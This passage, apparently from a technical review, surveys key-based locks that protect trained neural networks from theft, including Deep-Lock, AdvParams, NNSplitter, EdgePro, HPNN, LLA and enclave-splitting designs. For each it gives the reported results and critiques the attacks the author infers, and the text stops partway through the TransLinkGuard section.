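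The ranking of the three transforms depends on the task. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) used them to defend against adversarial examples and let an attacker run the same kind of search for the key. With the estimated key, the attacker fooled the network 77.76% of the time when the network used negatives, 3.27% with FFX and 3.70% with shuffling. Shuffling withstood the search both as a defence and as a lock, while FFX withstood it only as a defence, although the number of possible keys was the same in both uses.

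That is some evidence for shuffling, but easier attacks exist. Someone who sees a single picture both before and after shuffling can usually work out the whole key. A CIFAR-10 picture has 64 blocks of 4 by 4, all shuffled in the same secret order, so the thief only has to match the 64 values at each position within a block with the position they came from. A thief without such a pair could put a 48 × 48 table of adjustable numbers in front of the stolen network and train only those 2,304 numbers. The table would not have to be a true shuffle, as long as the network could classify the pictures it produced. Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on the shuffling lock, though a comparable one has worked on another design, AuthNet.

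### Moving the shuffle inside the network

To allow more keys, AprilPyone and Kiya shuffled the signals between layers instead of the picture. A picture has three colour values per pixel, while these signals have 64 to 512 channels, so even 2-by-2 blocks allow between 256! and 2048! possible orders. Accuracy with the right key also stays closer to that of an unprotected network. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* tests the shuffle at five places in a ResNet-18, with a separate locked network for each. The table includes the results of the pair-swapping search and of retraining on 1,000 pictures.

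| Where the shuffle acts | Possible keys | Right key | Key found by search | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the initial layer | 256! | 94.83% | 20.17% | 69.42% |
| First group of layers | 256! | 95.38% | 16.35% | 78.54% |
| Second group | 512! | 95.16% | 23.58% | 74.94% |
| Third group | 1024! | 95.39% | 50.13% | 80.99% |
| Fourth group | 2048! | 95.21% | 89.30% | 94.63% |

The lock with by far the most keys was the easiest to break. After the fourth group, a ResNet-18 only averages each channel and applies one last layer of weights, so each value that the search puts in the right place can slightly improve the final scores. This would explain why a step-by-step search works so well there. Retraining on 100 pictures restored that network to 87.43%, but retraining on 500 gave only 73.28%. The attack was therefore unstable, and a more careful thief might have done better at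 other depths too.

The researchers point out that a real thief would not know where in the network the shuffle acts, but this is a modest obstacle when the network has only 18 layers.

### Segmentation

All these locks require the owner to train the network with the key and retrain it to change the key. *An Access Control Method with Secret Key for Semantic Segmentation Models* (Nagamori, Iijima and Kiya, 2022) describes a lock that requires neither. Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches, writes each patch as a row of numbers x, and multiplies x by a learned matrix E before any other processing.

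After training, the owner picks a secret invertible matrix A and replaces E with E′ = AE. The customer multiplies each patch by the inverse of A, and the two cancel out:

(xA⁻¹)(AE) = xE

The rest of the network receives exactly the numbers it would have received without the lock, so the customer loses no accuracy. The usual score in this field is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over categories, where 1 is perfect. On a set of street scenes, the best network scored 0.7550 with the key and an average of 0.0201 with 50 random wrong keys. None of the networks scored above 0.04 with any of the wrong keys.

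Nagamori and colleagues tested the lock only against random keys. The algebra that makes the lock lossless also weakens it, because someone with enough patches both before and after encryption can solve for the key as a set of linear equations. One large picture could supply enough patches. A thief with no such patches could retrain E alone, since every other weight is intact. Even that may be unnecessary. The researchers started their training from existing pre-trained weights, and if a thief can obtain the same weights, the original E would probably be a good substitute for the encrypted one. These attacks are inferences from the design, and nobody seems to have tested them.

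### Wrong answers unless a mark is present

Other designers add only a small mark to the picture and train the network to classify marked pictures correctly and unmarked ones incorrectly. *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* describes one such lock, M-LOCK. Half of the training pictures get a small pattern and keep their true labels, while the other half stay unmarked and get wrong labels. The wrong label can be the same for every picture, the one after the true label in the list, or random. The paper suggests that a scratch on a camera lens could serve as the mark, which would tie the network to one device.

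On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 90% on marked pictures. On unmarked pictures, it was 10.20% after training with a single wrong label, 1.48% with the next label and 8.06% with random labels. A thief can reverse the next-label rule, as with SSAT. Random labels avoid this, but the network may still classify many unmarked pictures correctly. On German traffic signs, the network trained with random labels classified 46% to 49% of unmarked signs correctly, depending on the pattern, although according to the paper's text every version got more than 90% of them wrong. Random labels contradict one another, so the network may have relied on what it had learned from the marked signs.

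The M-LOCK experiments do not test whether the lock can be removed or the mark forged. Xu and colleagues argue that this kind of training mainly changes the last layers, and that because the earlier layers still recognise unmarked pictures equally well, a thief who fine-tunes the network has little to repair.

Their own lock, IDEA, is meant to make the early layers depend on the key too. A separate network hides the key in each picture as a faint disturbance that differs between pictures. The owner trains three classifiers. One learns to recognise pictures with the correct key. The other two receive pictures with no key or a wrong one, and training pushes their internal signals to share as little information as possible with those of the first classifier. Finally, the owner trains a single network to imitate all three, matching their answers and their internal signals at four depths, and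 gives the customer only this network.

Without the key, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 locked in this way was as close to chance on other datasets as on CIFAR-10, at 1% on Caltech-101 and 2% on the traffic signs. Another network, SENet, scored 1.79% on CIFAR-10, well below the 10% expected from guessing, so its wrong answers probably follow a pattern.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the locked networks on 5% to 20% of the training data for 100 epochs, a much more serious attempt than 30 epochs on 1,000 pictures. Accuracy rose with the amount of data but stayed well below that of the unprotected networks. They also froze a network locked on CIFAR-10 and trained only a new last layer for Caltech-101, which gave 54.62% accuracy, against 68.17% for an unprotected network. They attributed the gap to meaningless internal signals, but the new layer could not have sorted pictures into about a hundred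 categories with that accuracy unless the signals still carried a good deal of meaning.

They also found that a longer key can weaken the lock. When the key had one bit for every pixel of an ImageNet image, the network had more trouble distinguishing the right key from wrong ones, so they shortened the key to 1,024 bits and repeated it across the image.

### Forging the mark

Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AUTHNET*, ran the most informative test of a forged key. Their lock starts from a trained network and picks out a few units in a middle layer that are normally almost silent, about 5% of the layer. They then calculate a fixed change to the picture that wakes these units up:

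new picture = mask × picture + offset

The mask and the offset are the key. The method freezes the network's earlier layers and retrains the later ones to give correct answers to pictures transformed with the key and random answers to ordinary pictures. Accuracy for customers, who have the key, fell by little more than one percentage point on average. Accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged about 22% over six networks and was highest on an AlexNet, at 34.84%.

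Cai and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the key is hard to find. Using a small network for handwritten digits, they calculated how far a correctly keyed picture can change before the answer might change. The distance was 0.00492, compared with 0.02554 for an ordinary network, so the locked network is about five times as sensitive (they say nearly ten). They also sampled keys at random and found that the surrounding pictures mostly gave wrong answers. But sensitivity near the true key doesn't show whether other keys work elsewhere, and random sampling is a poor way to look for them.

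They found such keys with their own attack, in which the thief freezes the stolen network and trains only a new mask and offset on labelled pictures, by gradient descent. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data (2,500 pictures), a forged key gave 71.13% accuracy on ResNet-18. With 10% (5,000 pictures), one gave 70.93% on VGG13, an older image network. A thief with that many pictures could probably do about as well by training a network from scratch. The result on a larger network, ResNet-50, is more serious. Cai and colleagues had trained it to sort CIFAR-100 into broad categories, and it scored 74.54% with the true key. With 2% of the data (1,000 pictures), a forged key gave 66.54%, which is almost certainly far higher than a new network could reach with so few.

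IDEA resisted a similar attack much better than AuthNet. When Xu and colleagues trained a network to forge keyed pictures from ordinary ones alone, the best result on any dataset was 22.13%. One likely reason is that IDEA's training includes wrong keys, while AuthNet's includes only pictures with the right key or no key.

Cai and colleagues also simulated a thief who has seen pictures before and after the change. The thief averages the differences between them over 100 pairs, which gave 42.29% on VGG13. This simulation underestimates the danger because the change is a multiplication and an addition, so two pairs in which a pixel has different values are enough to solve for its mask and offset, apart from rounding. Cai and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the keyed pictures, which would force the thief to collect more pairs.

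### A control layer that a thief can delete

M-LOCK's designers considered using two networks, one good and one bad, with a detector to choose between them, but rejected the idea because a thief who holds the weights could keep the good one. The lock in *ActiveGuard* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2021) has much the same weakness. It doesn't change the classifier's weights, but adds a control layer at the end that replaces the classifier's answers with random ones.

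To unlock the model, a customer submits one adversarial example, which the network assigns to a chosen class with an unusually low confidence, such as 0.40. The control layer checks whether the confidence is within 0.01 of a permitted value, and if it is, the program reloads the model without that layer. Each combination of class and confidence identifies one customer. The model's accuracy for customers was 91.46% on CIFAR-10 and 99.15% on handwritten digits, compared with 10% and 8.92% for everyone else.

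A white-box attacker can delete the control layer and recover the full 91.46% accuracy with no data or training. Xue and colleagues did not test this attack. They tested the lock only against forged examples from attackers who knew nothing about how it worked, and at most 0.1% of those examples passed. An attacker who did know could use the stolen network to make valid examples by the owner's method. The paper also reports that ActiveGuard survives fine-tuning and pruning, but those experiments tested a watermark in the weights, not the control layer.

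## Encrypting or withholding the weights

ActiveGuard adds a control layer but leaves the weights behind it usable. An owner can instead encrypt the weights, so that a stolen file does not contain a working network. Encryption needs no special training, so it also suits a model that is already trained.

### Deep-Lock

Manaar Alam and three colleagues designed *Deep-Lock* to encrypt every parameter of a trained network, and later published an extended version, *NN-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2022). The lock works in four steps:

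1. The owner chooses one secret master key.
2. A key schedule, a fixed procedure that stretches a short key into a long series, produces a separate key for every parameter.
3. The program combines each parameter with its own key and passes it through an S-box, a table that replaces each possible byte with another. The table comes from AES, a very widely used cipher.
4. When a customer runs the model, the program derives the same keys from the master key and reverses the encryption.

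For one byte w of a weight and one byte k of its key, a step of this kind stores

c = S(w ⊕ k)

and recovers the weight as w = S⁻¹(c) ⊕ k. S is the table, and ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Decryption restores the original weights, so the authorised accuracy is that of the original network. Without the key, the network only guesses.

The designers also fine-tuned a locked network on a tenth of the training data, and its accuracy stayed at chance level, far below what the same attack recovered from HPNN. But this mostly shows that the encrypted weights were a bad starting point. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 pictures, and a new network trained on those would do far better than chance. Encrypted weights are probably worse to start from than ordinary random ones, because scrambling the bytes of a number can make it extremely large or small. A thief would do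 better to discard them and train from scratch. Full encryption therefore makes the stolen weights worthless, which is the most any use lock can do.

These locks require extra time and storage. In *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (2023), Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured how long locked networks took to process 1,000 inputs, including decryption, using Deep-Lock and their own lock, EdgePro.

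| Network | Unprotected | Deep-Lock | EdgePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.50 s | 0.73 s | 0.62 s |
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 s | 1.80 s | 0.90 s |
| VGG-19 | 0.86 s | 3.46 s | 1.83 s |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.04 s | 1.76 s | 1.39 s |

Deep-Lock also doubled the size of each stored model. Encryption does not normally lengthen data, so the implementation probably stored a key next to every parameter, which a key schedule should make unnecessary. The delay depends on how often the program decrypts the weights. If it decrypts them only once, when it loads the model, the average delay per picture soon becomes negligible, but the decrypted weights stay in memory for as long as the program runs.

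### Plain weights in memory

A processor needs a weight's true value to multiply a signal by that weight, so a cipher like Deep-Lock's protects the stored file but not the model in use. Anyone who can read the computer's memory while the weights are decrypted can copy them without attacking the cipher.

Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) explain this limit for their own lock in *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*. The lock encrypts some of a network's weights with keys derived from the hardware of one machine. It protects against an attacker who gets the file from an update, a backup or a firmware download and studies it without running it. An attacker who can watch the program run is much harder to stop. Even if the program decrypts each piece only when needed, the attacker can wait until it has decrypted every piece at least once. They leave defending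 against this attacker to future work.

*Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024), from the Austrian research centre SCCH, describes a version of weight encryption that keeps the model encrypted in memory and decrypts the weights only during execution. This shortens the time each weight is exposed. But an ordinary image classifier uses nearly all its weights for every prediction, so an attacker who saves each weight as it is decrypted can copy nearly the whole model while it classifies a single picture.

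A paying customer is best placed to do this, because they have a valid key and control the computer. This kind of lock therefore works best against people who steal a file but have no access to an authorised machine. It offers little to a developer who wants outsiders to run a model freely without changing its values, since all of them would have the unencrypted weights.

Some methods, such as garbled circuits, compute on encoded numbers without decrypting them, but Chen and colleagues consider these methods too slow for small devices. The more common approach is to decrypt the numbers inside an enclave.

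A thief who already knows some of the true weights may not need to read the memory. The S-box is public, so a known byte w and its encrypted form c give the key for that byte: k = S⁻¹(c) ⊕ w. A thief could know such bytes if the owner started from a public model and left a few layers unchanged. If the key schedule can run backwards, as it can in AES, a short run of consecutive keys would then reveal the master key and every other weight. This attack is an inference from the design and may not work on every version of the lock. Dorfmeister and colleagues give each encrypted weight an independent key, so knowing one weight should not help with the next, but they have to store a random string as long as the weight for each one. SCCH considers attacks from known weights possible against its scheme but unlikely to succeed.

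### AdvParams: changing the most sensitive weights

Dorfmeister and colleagues encrypt only some of the weights to save time. An owner can change far fewer, only those that matter most. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, find those weights with a method that attackers use to make adversarial examples.

They feed 300 labelled pictures to the trained network and calculate, for every weight w in a chosen layer, how steeply the loss L rises or falls as w changes. They pick the weight with the steepest slope and push it in the direction that makes the loss worse, by

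η = θ · sign(∂L/∂w) · (largest weight − smallest weight)

where θ is 0.07. In a layer whose weights run from −0.4 to 0.6, each push is 0.07. They then repeat the calculation, moving on to another layer after a set number of pushes, and stop when the loss passes 12 or 15. A ten-class network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of about 2.3, so a network with a loss of 12 is confidently wrong. A limit keeps the changed weights within the layer's normal range, so that a thief cannot spot them by their size. The key is the list of changed positions and the amount added at each.

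The table shows how little they had to change. In the fine-tuning attack, the thief trains the model for 100 epochs on a tenth of the test set (about 1,000 pictures). In the reversal attack, the thief knows the method, searches for the weights it would have changed, and subtracts the changes.

| Network and dataset | Weights changed | Original | Locked | Fine-tuned | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
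| DenseNet, Fashion-MNIST | 23 of 329,677 | 91.01% | 10.36% | 51.14% | 56.28% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 47 of 850,864 | 92.02% | 10.86% | 43.80% | 62.03% |
| AlexNet, German traffic signs | 48 of 23,398,080 | 94.85% | 6.94% | 61.66% | 63.92% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the lock withstands both attacks. The fine-tuning figures do not support this, because the attack was too weak. A new network trained on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures usually gets about 80% right, so a thief who has all but 23 of the correct weights should do better than 51.14%. Accuracy was also still climbing when the test stopped, having risen 7 points in the last ten epochs.

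The reversal attack did better on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it reached 62.03% accuracy, compared with roughly 50% for a network trained from scratch on 1,000 pictures. Xue and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the network after reversing some of the changes, which would be the natural next step for a thief. They also state that accuracy stayed as low as 17.64% after all their attacks, but that figure matches only the best result of the pruning attack, the weakest of the three.

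### Chaotic weights

According to the survey by Xue and colleagues, Lin and colleagues' scheme, called chaotic weights, swaps the positions of weights within convolutional and fully connected layers without changing their values. The new order comes from a chaotic map, a formula that, when applied repeatedly, sends two almost identical starting points to very different places. The formula's settings can therefore serve as a short key for a very long list of swaps. The network gives wrong answers unless the swaps are reversed.

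Xue and colleagues write in *AdvParams* that this scheme alters a substantial share of the weights, whereas theirs alters a few dozen. A thief gets all the correct weight values but not their positions. If the owner has moved nearly all the weights, the stolen network should resemble a freshly initialised one, with weights of a sensible size but without the patterns built by training. Fine-tuning it would then recover little more than training from scratch. This is a prediction from the design, and it would fail if the owner moved only whole filters, since the patterns inside each filter would survive. The survey warns that encrypting weights this way may affect performance or be slow.

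### NNSplitter

In *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the owner again changes a small number of weights and keeps their positions and true values in an enclave. The method considers only weights very close to a constant c, near the middle of the layers' values. For a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, c was −0.0007, and a weight could differ from it by at most 0.0001. A second, smaller network then proposes one or more filters in each layer from which to choose these weights. It learns by trial and error, and its reward is higher the further the locked network's accuracy falls.

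An optimiser sets new values for the chosen weights to raise the loss as much as possible with as few changes as possible. The cycle repeats until accuracy stops falling. Because all the hidden weights had nearly the same value, the key stores that value only once. For 300 weights, it contains 300 positions and one value, instead of 600 numbers. Accuracy for authorised users stayed within 0.01 points of the original.

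Changing 275 of a ResNet-18's 11.17 million weights, or 0.002%, lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.07% to 10.00%. On CIFAR-100, 96 changes to a much smaller ResNet-20 lowered its accuracy from 68.28% to 1.31%. The drop depended mostly on which weights were changed. When Zhou and colleagues chose 275 of the ResNet-18's weights at random and optimised the new values in the same way, accuracy fell only to 91.35%. When they chose the filters at random but kept the rest of the method, they needed 26% to 125% more changes to reduce the networks to random guessing.

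They also found that the changes must be spread across the layers. When they confined the same number of changes to the last layer of a VGG-11, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and fine-tuning largely reversed the drop. Confining them to the first layer ruined the network's accuracy, but fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data undid this lock too. When the changes were spread over all the layers, the same fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 10.78% to only 48.75%, compared with 92.39% for the original network.

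The 48.75% is poor evidence of what an attacker could achieve, because it is well below what a thief could probably get by training a new network on those 5,000 pictures. In another test in the same paper, Zhou and colleagues hid the scale and bias factors of the normalisation layers instead, and fine-tuning raised accuracy to 59.15%. In the passport attack by Chen, Tian and colleagues, training only those factors on the same share of CIFAR-10 gave 83.62% with an AlexNet. The networks differ, but the gap is another reason to doubt the 48.75%, since it suggests that a thief does much better by repairing only the numbers that might be wrong than by retraining everything.

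The technique that shortens NNSplitter's key may also help such a thief. Anyone who knows the technique knows that every hidden weight was originally almost zero and is now probably larger, so they need to find only the positions. Zhou and colleagues tested a crude version of this attack, in which the thief cuts every large weight down to a common limit. Accuracy rose but stayed below 50%, because the cuts also damaged large weights that were correct. A more patient thief could set suspicious weights to zero one at a time and keep each change that improved accuracy on a few labelled pictures. The thief could use the gradient to estimate quickly which weights to try first. Zhou and colleagues argue that their optimiser makes the changed weights hard to find from gradients, but they report no experiment that tests this.

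### EdgePro

EdgePro leaves all the weights readable but withholds instructions for using them. Chen and colleagues pick 5% of the neurons (units) in each layer at random. When an authorised customer runs the network, the program replaces each chosen neuron's activation (the number it passes on) with a fixed secret value between 0 and 1. It also multiplies each layer's output by a secret scale factor. The key consists of the chosen neurons' positions, their fixed activations and the scale factors.

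The network must learn to depend on the key. Chen and colleagues split the training pictures into two halves and alternate between them, using the key and correct labels for one half, and no key and wrong labels for the other. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 87.10% with the key and 11.71% without it, compared with 87.28% for an unprotected network. Across twelve networks, the protection lowered customers' scores by less than one percentage point on average.

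EdgePro chooses the neurons at random so that a thief cannot predict them as in the reversal attack on AdvParams. Five other selection methods, which favoured less important neurons, produced locks that worked about equally well. Random choice failed in NNSplitter because it has to disable a finished network, whereas EdgePro trains the network around the chosen neurons.

To test whether a thief could recover the key, one or two neurons were locked in LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits. The attacker knew the scale factors and tried neurons and activations one after another. With one locked neuron, the search took between 16 seconds and 28 minutes. In one case the owner locked neuron 29 of the fourth layer at 0.7, and the attacker reached 97.90% accuracy with neuron 1 at 0.5, so a substitute key worked nearly as well as the real one. With two locked neurons, the search took more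 than 13 hours when the attacker knew which layers to search, and did not finish in the time allowed when the attacker didn't know.

The steep rise shows only that trying every combination is slow, although Chen and colleagues take it as a sign that locking more neurons makes the lock secure. A locked neuron outputs the same number for every picture, so its whole effect on the next layer is a constant, which a thief could absorb into that layer's biases. The thief could freeze the other weights and train only the biases, a scale factor per layer, and a multiplier on each neuron that can reduce its output or set it to zero. Gradient descent would adjust all of these together, and the computation required would not multiply with each additional locked neuron. This attack is an inference from the equations, and EdgePro's designers did not test it.

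EdgePro's fine-tuning test was brief. The thief had 10% of the test data and trained for 10 epochs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, or about 160 training steps at the original batch size, and for 20 epochs on two harder datasets. On the harder datasets, the attack recovered about a quarter as much accuracy from EdgePro as from three earlier locks. The comparison excluded Deep-Lock on the ground that an encrypted model cannot be fine-tuned. Pruning weakened the lock more on the easiest task. Removing the 60% of neurons with the lowest average activation raised a locked LeNet-5's accuracy from 11.10% to 62.33%, whereas a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose only to 22.53%.

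### What hiding less gives away

If all the weights are encrypted, every decryption has to process all of them, whereas AdvParams unlocks its ResNet by subtracting 47 numbers. The table compares locks tested on CIFAR-10. The second-to-last row is NNSplitter, and the last is the variant in which Zhou and colleagues hid the normalisation factors.

| Lock | Share hidden | Accuracy without the key | After fine-tuning | Thief's data |
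|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | 100% | chance | chance | 10% of training set |
| AdvParams, ResNet | 0.0055% | 10.86% | 43.80% | 10% of test set |
| NNSplitter, VGG-11 | 0.003% | 10.78% | 48.75% | 10% of training set |
| Normalisation factors, VGG-11 | 0.019% | 13.77% | 59.15% | 10% of training set |

All four locks look equally effective until someone retrains the network, so accuracy without the key is almost useless for judging how much of the model a thief could recover. AdvParams leaves more than 99.99% of the weights correct, including nearly everything that makes the model valuable, while Deep-Lock leaves none in usable form.

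Protection depends on how hard the missing numbers are to find or replace, which the share hidden does not determine. Zhou and colleagues hid more than six times as many numbers in the normalisation layers as in the filters, yet the thief recovered more. There are more than 2⁷⁰⁰ ways to choose 47 weights out of 850,864, but a thief attacking AdvParams can probably search for them step by step, as with passports.

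Hiding more of a model has drawbacks beyond the time spent on decryption. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of locked neurons in a ResNet-18 from 10% to 50%, accuracy for authorised users fell by 13.8% and each round of training took several times as long. They recommend locking 10%. Dorfmeister and colleagues encrypt randomly chosen weights and let the owner set the percentage in a layer, since encrypting more gives better protection but slows the model. In their worked example, a copied model's accuracy drops from 97% to 75%. They prefer an inaccurate copy to one that fails outright, because the thief may not notice the protection. However, a model with 75% accuracy is still useful for many purposes and is a good starting point for fine-tuning.

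Their research centre, SCCH, has since taken a similar view, naming fine-tuning of partly encrypted models as a major threat to its own method, although it gives no figures. The threat is greater when the owner started from a public model, as is common. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a thief who subtracts the public weights from the stolen ones may be able to spot the few that the owner altered to lock the model. AdvParams and NNSplitter both keep the altered weights within the layer's normal range, but that would not hide them from this comparison.

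## Keys held in chips and enclaves

Designers put the key in hardware so that customers can run the model without holding a secret they could pass on. Someone who copies the weights to another machine then gets only the locked version, even if a paying customer helps them. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with the key inside as a licence for everything the owner has locked to it.

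The customer can still query the working model as often as they like. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has the locked weights, a little of the training data and access to a working copy. They also assume that the attacker cannot read the key or run other models on the chip.

### HPNN: a key bit for each neuron

Chakraborty and two colleagues designed HPNN, the hardware-protected neural network, in 2020. It assigns one bit of the key to each of a chosen set of neurons. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function f. The chip flips the sign of the sum whenever the neuron's key bit k is 1:

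output = f((−1)ᵏ · (w · x + b))

Suppose the sum is 3 and f sets negative numbers to zero. With k = 0 the neuron outputs 3, and with k = 1 it outputs 0. A wrong bit therefore does the same damage as a scale factor with the wrong sign in a passport layer.

The owner chooses the key before training and trains the network with the sign flips in place, so the weights suit only that key. The chip stores the signs, so the model file contains only the weights.

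The fine-tuning attacks that *Deep-Lock* cites against HPNN reached 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, using a tenth of the training data. Unprotected networks in other papers on locks score about 91% on Fashion-MNIST and 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10, so the attacks fell well short of full accuracy. A new network trained from scratch on a tenth of Fashion-MNIST (6,000 pictures) would probably score around 85%, so the stolen weights gave the attacker no advantage. A new network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 (5,000 pictures) would probably score between 70% and 75%, so the stolen weights added a few points of accuracy.

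Fine-tuning is an inefficient way to attack HPNN because it adjusts every weight when only the signs are missing. Li and colleagues tried a more direct attack on language models locked with similar sign flips. They replaced each unknown bit of the key with a continuous variable between −1 and 1 and used gradient descent to find the values. The attacker could compare the locked model's answers with those of a working copy, which a paying customer always has. On one of the four models they tested, the attack recovered every bit of the key under several settings.

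### Keys that a chip never stores

A key in a chip's permanent memory stays there when the power is off, and someone with laboratory equipment may be able to read it. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, avoids storing the key. It is a small circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips from the same production line. The circuit's input is called the challenge, and its output the response.

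Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, use a PUF in which signals travel along a chain of components and produce a very short pulse. Whether the pulse is long and strong enough to register as a 1 depends on the exact speed of the components on that chip. Their lock works as follows:

1. The model's owner registers the chip by recording its response to a challenge, and derives a key from the response.
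2. The owner uses the key to rearrange the model's weights and change their values, then sends the result together with the challenge.
3. The customer's chip answers the challenge again, works out the same key and restores the weights.

The chip must produce the same key each time, but heat and changes in voltage can flip some of the response bits. Pan and colleagues therefore add an error-correcting code. If any two valid code words differ in at least d places, the code can correct (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, so a distance of 7 lets it correct three. Disturbances tend to flip several neighbouring bits at once, so Pan and colleagues also spread neighbouring bits apart before correcting them.

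A PUF makes the key hard to copy, but the lock can fail in other ways. The attack on a binary neural network with a PUF key recovered the key from the network's accuracy, without touching the circuit. The weights that Pan and colleagues restore on the customer's device are as exposed as any other decrypted weights while the model runs.

Existing chips also differ in ways that can be measured without a special circuit. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, counted the clock cycles that various graphics processors took to add numbers repeatedly. The count gives a fingerprint of at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities, which a thief could try one by one. Two pairs of different Nvidia cards also gave identical fingerprints, so such a key identifies a family of chips rather than a single device. Clifford and colleagues rate breaking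 a PUF lock as infeasible for someone with only the locked model, but they warn that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

They also propose softer locks, which make the model inefficient on other machines. In one, they train the model to work well only at a particular level of pruning, so that it runs fast only on chips that can skip the deleted weights. A thief can remove this lock with about as much effort as fine-tuning takes.

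### LLA: a shuffle inside a language model

HPNN comes from logic locking, in which chip designers add key-controlled parts to a circuit so that a dishonest factory cannot sell working copies. Li and colleagues found that HPNN barely harmed language models in most settings. These models have much redundancy, and earlier work had shown that removing a quarter of the layers from Llama2-13B lowers its performance only slightly. A lock therefore has to disrupt the few parts of the model that its performance depends on.

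A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, in which two large matrices process each token separately. Some values inside these models are abnormally large, and the models depend heavily on them. In one experiment on Llama-7B, suppressing the six largest outliers harmed the model more than deleting hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

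LLA locks the feed-forward part of the first block in which such outliers appear. It takes a finished model and needs no further training:

1. The owner runs sample text through the block and selects the neurons that contribute most to the outliers.
2. A rotation, which is a fixed matrix multiplication, spreads the importance of these neurons evenly among them.
3. A secret permutation shuffles the resulting values within groups of 16.
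4. The owner alters the second matrix so that it expects the values in shuffled order.

If R is the rotation, K the shuffle, and W₂ the original second matrix, the file contains W₂′ = KᵀRᵀW₂. The model then calculates

R · K · W₂′ = R · K · Kᵀ · Rᵀ · W₂ = W₂

so the rotation and shuffle cancel out and the authorised model gives its original answers. The chip performs K with a small network of switches at the output of its multiplication unit. Without it, the values reach the altered matrix in the wrong order. The rotation matters because, without it, some wrong keys happened to leave the most important neurons in place and the model still worked fairly well.

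Sixteen values need 56 switches, or 3.5 key bits per neuron. Protecting 2,048 neurons takes 128 such groups and a 7,168-bit key, and adds less than 0.1% to the model's arithmetic. The 56 bits for one group can produce only 16! different orders, about 2⁴⁴, but nobody could try every combination across all 128 groups.

Li and colleagues attacked LLA on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One attack mutated and recombined candidate keys. The other, which worked better, approximated the shuffle with adjustable numbers and tuned them by gradient descent. The attacker returned at most 86% of the protected neurons to their correct places when 256 were protected, and at most 38% when 8,192 were. These results are the best of three attempts, each running for no more than two hours on one workstation, which is much less effort than a competitor would put into getting an expensive model.

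Li and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. They argue that training with an incorrect key could cost more than training a model from scratch, but a thief would not need to keep any key. The rotation, the shuffle and the second matrix multiply out to one ordinary matrix, which the thief could retrain without changing the rest of the model. In the smallest model, this matrix has about 28 million weights, less than 1% of the total. Li and colleagues concede that someone with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole protected block to imitate the working model, and they leave a defence against this broader attack to future work.

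### Sharing the work with an untrusted processor

LLA needs a new kind of accelerator, but many processors already have an enclave. The simplest way to use one is to run the whole model inside it, so that the weights never leave. But enclaves on phones and personal computers may have 128 MB of memory or less and cannot use the graphics processor. Running the whole model in an enclave can be up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). Recent Nvidia server chips have a protected mode that can run complete models, but most customer devices don't have these chips.

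Designers therefore split the work between the enclave, which stores the secrets and does the light operations, and the graphics processor, which does the heavy matrix multiplications. NNSplitter, for example, keeps the true values of a few hundred weights in an enclave. In most later designs, the owner scrambles whole matrices before sending them to the graphics processor, and the enclave unscrambles the results.

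ShadowNet, from 2023, splits a model's computation between an enclave and a graphics processor. The enclave adds random noise to a layer's input, and the graphics processor applies scrambled filters to the noisy input. The enclave then subtracts the effect of the noise and reverses the scrambling. It also runs the activation functions.

Zhang and colleagues tested ShadowNet and four designs that kept selected layers or weights in the enclave. Their attacker had a public model similar to the victim's and could query the victim with less than 1% as many inputs as its training set contained. When the whole model was inside the enclave, the attacker could use only its answers. Copies made from the split designs were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made that way. The split designs therefore gave little protection, since copies of a fully exposed model were 4.24 times as accurate.

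They blame the usual practice of fine-tuning a public model on private data before deciding which part to hide. By then, the fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the network. Their alternative, TEESlice, starts with an untouched public model outside the enclave, attaches small pieces to it, trains only those pieces on the private data, and keeps them all inside the enclave. In their tests, TEESlice leaked no more than a fully enclosed model, with less than a tenth of the computation of the other split designs, and lost no accuracy. The private pieces must fit in the enclave, so the method suits models that differ little from a public one.

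### From hidden order to hidden direction

TransLinkGuard (2024) scrambles a language model by reordering its weights, with different secret orders in each layer. Most of the model can run on the graphics processor alone, because each layer's input arrives in an order that matches its weights. But at one point in each layer, the enclave has to put the signals into a new secret order.

The attacker sees the signals both before and after the enclave reorders them. If the enclave only moved the numbers around, anyone could match them up and read off the order. It therefore adds a random mask m to the signal a before reordering it. Leaving the reordering aside, the graphics processor computes

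(a + m)W = aW + mW

and the enclave subtracts mW to recover the answer.

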